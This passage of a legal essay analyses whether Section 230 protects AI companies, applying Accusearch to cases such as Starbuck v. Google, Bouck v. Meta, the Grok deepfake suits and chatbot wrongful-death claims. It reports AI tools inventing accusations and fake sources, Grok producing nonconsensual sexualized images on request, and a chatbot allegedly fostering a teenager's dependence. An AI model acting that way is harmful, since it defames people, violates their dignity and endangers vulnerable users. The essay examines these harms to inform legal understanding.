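Accusearch passed on phone records more or less as the phone companies had compiled them, so its likeness to a model that assembles information must lie in the court's broad definition of development as making information available or usable. Suppose a model gathers a woman's employer, her gym and her children's school from three websites and puts them in one paragraph. Each fact was already public, but a stalker can now use them together. This fits the court's definition fairly well, but the case is weaker than the one against Accusearch, because outsiders had no lawful way to see the phone records at all.

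The comparison is unnecessary when a model combines true facts into a false statement. CRS describes a suit over a Bing summary that allegedly mixed facts about the plaintiff with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact was true of one of the men, but the claim that they all described the same man was new, and a court could call that creation.

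*Generative AI Meets Section 230*, a 2025 law-review comment by Cistulli, also discusses *Accusearch* and suggests that AI tools could face similar liability if they generate false or unlawful material "rather than merely retrieving or organizing data". This gets the case nearly backwards, because Accusearch lost even though it retrieved all its data through hired researchers. The ruling is most threatening to a company whose best argument is that its model only retrieved something.

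### Five outputs

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced about the activist Robert Starbuck between August and October 2025. Two of them concern the abuse or stalking of an ex-wife who does not exist, and Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up their sources. If he is right, Google's model created these accusations, because they came from neither an earlier author nor a user who merely asked about him. The statute covers "creation *or* development", so a court can reach this conclusion without relying on the broad meaning of "development" in *Accusearch*. Whether Google is "responsible" for a creation it did not want is a separate question. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so the judge did not need to decide the point when she denied the motion in July 2026.

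A faithful paraphrase is a harder case. Suppose a blog falsely says that a restaurant poisoned its customers, and a chatbot repeats the claim in different words. Bambauer and Surdeanu would expect protection, and The Volokh Conspiracy concedes in a footnote that an accurate summary may be immune. The statute gives them some support because it defines protected services to include software that can "digest" or "translate" content. The chatbot chose the wording, but the accusation came from the blog. If few people would otherwise have found the blog, the chatbot may have "developed" the accusation in the *Accusearch* sense, but so would a search engine that led people to it. The paraphrase does have to be faithful, however. A model that writes "the restaurant poisoned people" instead of "a blogger claims that the restaurant poisoned people" has arguably added something of its own by dropping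 the attribution.

A verbatim snippet seems the easiest case for protection because the software writes nothing, and in *O'Kroley* the Sixth Circuit protected Google even though its snippet was misleading. The page listed two unrelated cases, and the snippet created a false impression by cutting out the text between them. Henderson and colleagues doubt that courts would be as willing to protect a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical page's list of things *not* to do. This example is hard to reconcile with *O'Kroley* unless courts ask how badly the cut distorted the original. The Fourth Circuit came close to asking that in the Public Data case, so O'Kroley might have a better chance in that court today.

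Miers's original argument is strongest when the user supplies a lie and the model only polishes it. If a user writes that a named colleague steals from the till and asks for better grammar, the accusation belongs to the user, and the model has neither created nor developed it in any sense that matters to the colleague. But models often add things. JD Supra's *Defamatory Bots and Section 230* describes giving a chatbot text that called certain people "criminals" and receiving a reply that they had "criminal records". The original word might pass as opinion or exaggeration, but the reply made a checkable factual claim that was false. On those facts, the model created the part most likely to support a libel suit, even though the user's text had steered it that way.

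None of these writers works through the last example, a private phone number that a model memorized in training and gives to anyone who asks, so the answer is an inference from the Tenth Circuit's definition. On an ordinary reading of the statute, the company has a good defense, because the number is accurate and somebody else wrote it down, so the model has not created it. *Accusearch* weakens that defense. The number was hard to find in an enormous body of text, and then was stored in the model's internal values, where no person could read it. A prompt brings it out in usable form, which is close to the court's example of developing the latent image in a photograph.

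The argument is stronger if the number came from a leaked file or a page its owner had deleted than if it is still in a public directory. A leaked file also raises doubt about whether anyone "provided" the number for use online. Bambauer and Surdeanu set that problem aside because they believed ChatGPT had trained only on material from the internet, but developers also train on text that nobody has posted, including answers their contractors write.

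A search engine that displays the same number also makes it available, so the definition of development covers the search engine too. Under *Accusearch*, any difference between the model and the search engine has to come from the word "responsible".

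## Whether the company is responsible for what is harmful in the output

Under *Accusearch*, a company whose search engine or chatbot reveals a private phone number is not responsible for developing it unless the company specifically encouraged what is harmful about it. A developer that scraped much of the web did not seek out any particular person's number. The developer would be in a worse position if it sold the model as a way to look people up, because private information would then be the product. One court has ruled against LiveRamp, a data company accused of selling files on individuals, on the ground that it was at least partly responsible for creating or developing the files. Goldman objects to the court's imprecise language about a defendant that "shapes" content, but the result is consistent with *Accusearch*.

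### The neutrality defense

AI companies can use the same reasoning to defend invented outputs. AOL kept its protection in *Ben Ezra* because it had asked for stock quotes but not for the errors in them. An AI company likewise wants accurate answers. If its chatbot falsely calls a man a thief, the offending content is the false accusation, which nobody at the company asked for. Hartz's statement that a service is responsible "only if" it specifically encourages what is offensive would, read literally, decide the case in the company's favor.

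A plaintiff might answer that the company knew its model made things up, but that knowledge is weak support for holding it responsible under Section 230. The radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer, argued that the company knew of the chatbot's "proclivity to invent lies" and left it online, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He was trying to prove recklessness under defamation law, though the same fact could bear on responsibility under Section 230. Accusearch knew that its researchers used illegal means to fill its orders. OpenAI knew only that some answers would be wrong, just as AOL must have known that a feed of stock prices would sometimes contain errors.

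A better reply is that Hartz wrote the encouragement limit for "development", and it may not apply to "creation". He needed the limit to narrow his broad definition of development, but creation needs no such narrowing, since nobody thinks a message board creates its users' posts. A newspaper that names the wrong man as a murderer is responsible for the article in the ordinary sense, even though it wanted to get the name right. However, the statute covers anyone "responsible" for "creation or development", so "responsible" applies to both, and Hartz equated responsibility with fault. A company could therefore argue that it is not responsible for a libel its software assembled without anyone's knowledge, because nobody was at fault.

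Even if a court accepted that argument, the company would still have to meet the statute's third condition, that *another* provider supplied the information. AOL could identify its vendor as the source, but a company whose model invented an accusation usually has no other provider to identify, so it would lose the protection even if it was blameless. This is the stronger reply because it doesn't depend on what "responsible" means. It also limits the neutrality defense to outputs that have an outside source, such as a faithful paraphrase of someone else's libel.

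Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, applies similar reasoning to Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. Users often ask Grok whether a viral war video is real. Villanueva accepts that X could call Grok a neutral tool when it only finds other people's reporting, but thinks the argument weakens once Grok writes its own verdict. He compares the verdict to the misleading summaries in the Public Data case because it is separate information from the video. X's neutrality toward the video would not excuse an error that Grok added.

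### Paid raters and paid researchers

AI developers pay people to write and rate answers, much as Accusearch paid its researchers, but the resemblance is mostly superficial. Accusearch paid for the unlawful content itself, while a developer that pays for helpful and accurate answers is closer to AOL, which paid for stock quotes.

Payment could still matter if the company paid for the wrong kind of ratings. Suppose it pays raters to score confident answers above admissions of ignorance. It has then encouraged guessing, and some guesses will be libelous. A court might call that a material contribution to the libels, but it is hard to see as *specific* encouragement of them. A developer that paid workers to approve sexualized pictures of real people would be much closer to Accusearch.

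Two allegations about xAI's training show the difference. In one complaint, plaintiffs allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, does not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. In a later complaint, the allegation is that xAI trains Grok on abusive images that Grok generated, as Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports. Failing to filter is careless, but xAI could still call it neutral. Knowingly training Grok on its own abusive images would be harder to defend, because that teaches the model to produce more of them.

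The clearest case of specific encouragement would be a feature that a company builds or advertises for an unlawful use. An image editor with a button for undressing people in photographs is not a neutral tool, because the button has hardly any lawful purpose. An empty prompt box is more like the comment box that the Ninth Circuit protected in *Roommates.com*. Products that make unprompted suggestions fall somewhere between the two. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* warns companies that they may lose protection if their AI tools enhance or revise users' content, or recommend content based on data about the user.

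### Bouck and Suddeth

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court for Northern California issued two rulings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The scammers promoted Chinese penny stocks to sell their own shares at inflated prices. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* compares the two decisions.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta*, who had fallen for the scheme, alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to go with an advertiser's message. Seeborg gave the example of a user who wants to promise astronomical weekly returns. The tool produces a batch of ads containing that promise, along with whatever else it calculates will be persuasive. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without "inspiration from the scammers", but wrote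 that the language "is still the creation of Meta". Meta therefore could not use Section 230 to have the case dismissed at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, an earlier case over scam ads in the same court. The judge there accepted that Meta might lose protection because its software optimized the appearance of ads to drive engagement. The facts alleged in *Bouck* are stronger because Meta's tool supplied some of the false words, not just a more attractive layout. An attractive layout helps honest advertisers just as much, so *Forrest* is hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral tool.

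In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to endorse investments. Eslinger (2026) notes in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that the plaintiffs sued over Meta's algorithms promoting the ads and did not allege that Meta had co-created them. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the scammers alone had chosen the false message, and Meta's promotional tools treated all content alike.

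Advantage+ Creative also embellishes an honest advertiser's message as readily as a scammer's, so Meta would have had a respectable argument that it was neutral under the specific encouragement test. But Seeborg, applying Ninth Circuit law, treated the generated text as Meta's own creation, so this neutrality did not protect Meta. *Bouck* therefore lends some support to the view that the specific encouragement test does not apply when a company creates the content itself. The factfinder at trial would still have had to separate the false claims that the scammers typed from those the tool added. If a scammer wrote the promise of huge returns and the tool only added a cheerful picture, the false claim came from the scammer.

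Seeborg also had to consider what Meta knew, because the plaintiffs accused it of aiding the fraud. Meta said that only software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this "confounding" and refused to let Meta plead ignorance on that basis. If courts applied the same reasoning to *Accusearch*, an AI company could be found to have known about an output even if no employee saw it. Goldman thinks Seeborg moved too quickly past the question of when a machine "knows" something. That criticism is fair, since a program can scan an ad without detecting the fraud in it.

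On June 11, 2026, however, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars some state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. The plaintiffs had overcome the Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped write the false ads. But that argument implied that Meta's own false statements had led them to buy shares, which brought their state-law suit within the Act. In July another judge of the same court agreed with Seeborg in two similar cases. Goldman doubts that the *Bouck* plaintiffs will try again under federal securities law, which is harder to satisfy. The Act would not bar a libel victim's suit, because libel does not depend on buying securities.

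Lawyers have paid more attention to the March ruling than to what followed it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarizes an article that treats *Forrest* and *Bouck* as evidence of an emerging trend in which courts are more reluctant to apply Section 230, at least at the pleading stage, when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed materially to unlawful content. The evidence for a trend is thin, since both are trial-court rulings based only on allegations.

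### The Grok lawsuits

Grok's sexualized images are a harder case than a libel the model invents, because the user asks for what the model produces. In December 2025, X opened Grok's image generation to all users. People could tag the chatbot under someone's photo with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok would post the result publicly. xAI restricted the feature on January 8, 2026, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). According to one complaint, cited in ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and between 41% and 65% of them had sexual content.

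xAI can argue that the user chose the victim, supplied the photo and gave the order. Its terms of service forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", and it says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. In July it sued one user, Terry Harwood, to make him pay for lawsuits brought by his victims. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) mocks the move, because Musk had played along with the trend. He had asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect".

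Musk's joke is weak evidence of specific encouragement. It involved a picture of himself, while the plaintiffs object to images made without consent. The Sixth Circuit protected Nik Richie even though he had welcomed worse behavior. The encouragement argument would be much stronger if the plaintiffs found internal messages showing that xAI wanted the traffic that nonconsensual images brought.

The original photo showed a clothed person, and Grok added the sexualized body that makes the new image harmful. The user and the company could therefore both be information content providers. Goldman, quoted in Reason, suggests that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, the image can be the company's creation even if the user inspired it. According to the plaintiffs, these users typed a plain request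 and Grok complied, so they did not defeat any elaborate safeguards.

No reported ruling in the Grok suits has decided whether Section 230 applies. In January 2026 Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, wrote that US courts had yet to settle the question for generative AI, and the Grok judges have so far dealt mainly with procedure:

- *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026) is a proposed class action that began in San José in January. Judge P. Casey Pitts, who also decided *Forrest*, let the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. In September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
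- Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York. In July a judge there refused to hold up the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked the Second Circuit to intervene, as Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports.
- Three Tennessee teenagers sued in California in March, alleging that Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, saw their case as a possible test of Section 230.

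xAI is also challenging a Minnesota law that bans AI "nudification" technology. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so xAI might have invoked it, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment arguments. The trial judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue. An appeals court has since put it on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. A company that defends its model's images as protected speech may find it awkward to say elsewhere that the images are somebody else's information.

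### Suing over conduct and design

Many plaintiffs have taken an approach close to Judge Tymkovich's, suing AI companies over their conduct rather than what they published. The San José complaint accuses xAI of defective design and of negligence in leaving out standard safety measures. St. Clair calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed". In the most important early ruling, a federal judge in Florida in May 2025 let most of a suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the surviving claims included wrongful death and unfair trade practices.

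OpenAI faces similar claims. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve wrongful-death suits against it, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Seeborg, the judge in *Bouck*, has let a federal suit over a murder-suicide continue, but his ruling concerned the suit's overlap with a state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

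Suing over a company's conduct works best when the harm does not depend on any particular statement, as when plaintiffs say that a company designed its chatbot to make a child dependent on it. This approach is less convincing for the Grok images. A complaint that xAI should have built better filters is still a complaint about what the images show, so it may treat xAI as a publisher under the Fourth Circuit's test. That would not protect xAI if the images are its own creation, because Section 230 lets courts treat a company as the publisher of its own information. Plaintiffs who show that the company is the source of the output therefore do not need to recast their claims as design claims.

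Several defendants have not relied on Section 230. Character Technologies had not raised it in the Florida case by October 2025, and one person Fortune (2025) interviewed took this as a tacit admission that the defense probably fails for chatbots. That may be right, but a company can also have better defenses. OpenAI defeated Walters's defamation suit in May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). In its motion, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory, that there was no evidence of actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood) and that Walters could recover no damages. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

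The FTC can still use the power it used against Accusearch. Villanueva argues that this power suits Grok's fact-checks better than Section 230 does, because the agency can look at whether a product's design misleads people into trusting it. But Section 230 applies to the FTC too, so the agency might have to prove, as it did against Accusearch, that the company helped to develop the output. Section 230 is less of an obstacle when the FTC challenges a company's own promises, as it did in 2025 over accuracy claims for a tool that detects AI writing. It is unclear how willing the agency is to bring such cases, since it has set aside a 2024 order on the ground that the order "unduly burdens AI innovation".

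### Appeals and proposed legislation

Appeal courts may take years to resolve these questions. When states and school districts sued over social media, the trial judge rejected part of Meta's Section 230 defense, and Meta appealed immediately. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nguyen, 2026). Like the Tenth Circuit in *General Steel*, it held that a defendant must normally wait for a final judgment to appeal.

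In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) argues that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits they should win, and will remove users' posts to avoid them. The privacy group EPIC responds that parties could drag cases out indefinitely if they could appeal every ruling separately. Under the decision, an AI company that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case, as Meta did in *Bouck*, must keep litigating or settle.

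Congress could settle the question sooner, but has not. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute's protection. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The bipartisan bill introduced in December 2025 to repeal Section 230 will lapse in the same way in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wants Congress to do the opposite. In *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), ITIF concedes that the present law probably does not cover novel AI content and proposes protecting anything "automatically generated" using information from another provider. It argues mainly that even weak lawsuits are expensive if a company cannot get them dismissed quickly, and that companies might respond by holding back AI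 features or charging more for them. However, the unsettled law did not stop X from opening Grok's image tools to everyone.

ITIF's proposal makes sense for accurate summaries of what other people wrote. But every model draws on other people's text, so the proposed wording could also protect accusations that no person had made. ITIF argued that suits over such errors would mostly fail anyway because software acts without malice. That argument applies to public figures, who must prove actual malice, but private individuals usually need to prove only negligence. ITIF expected false statements about private individuals to be rare, but those who were libeled would still be harmed.
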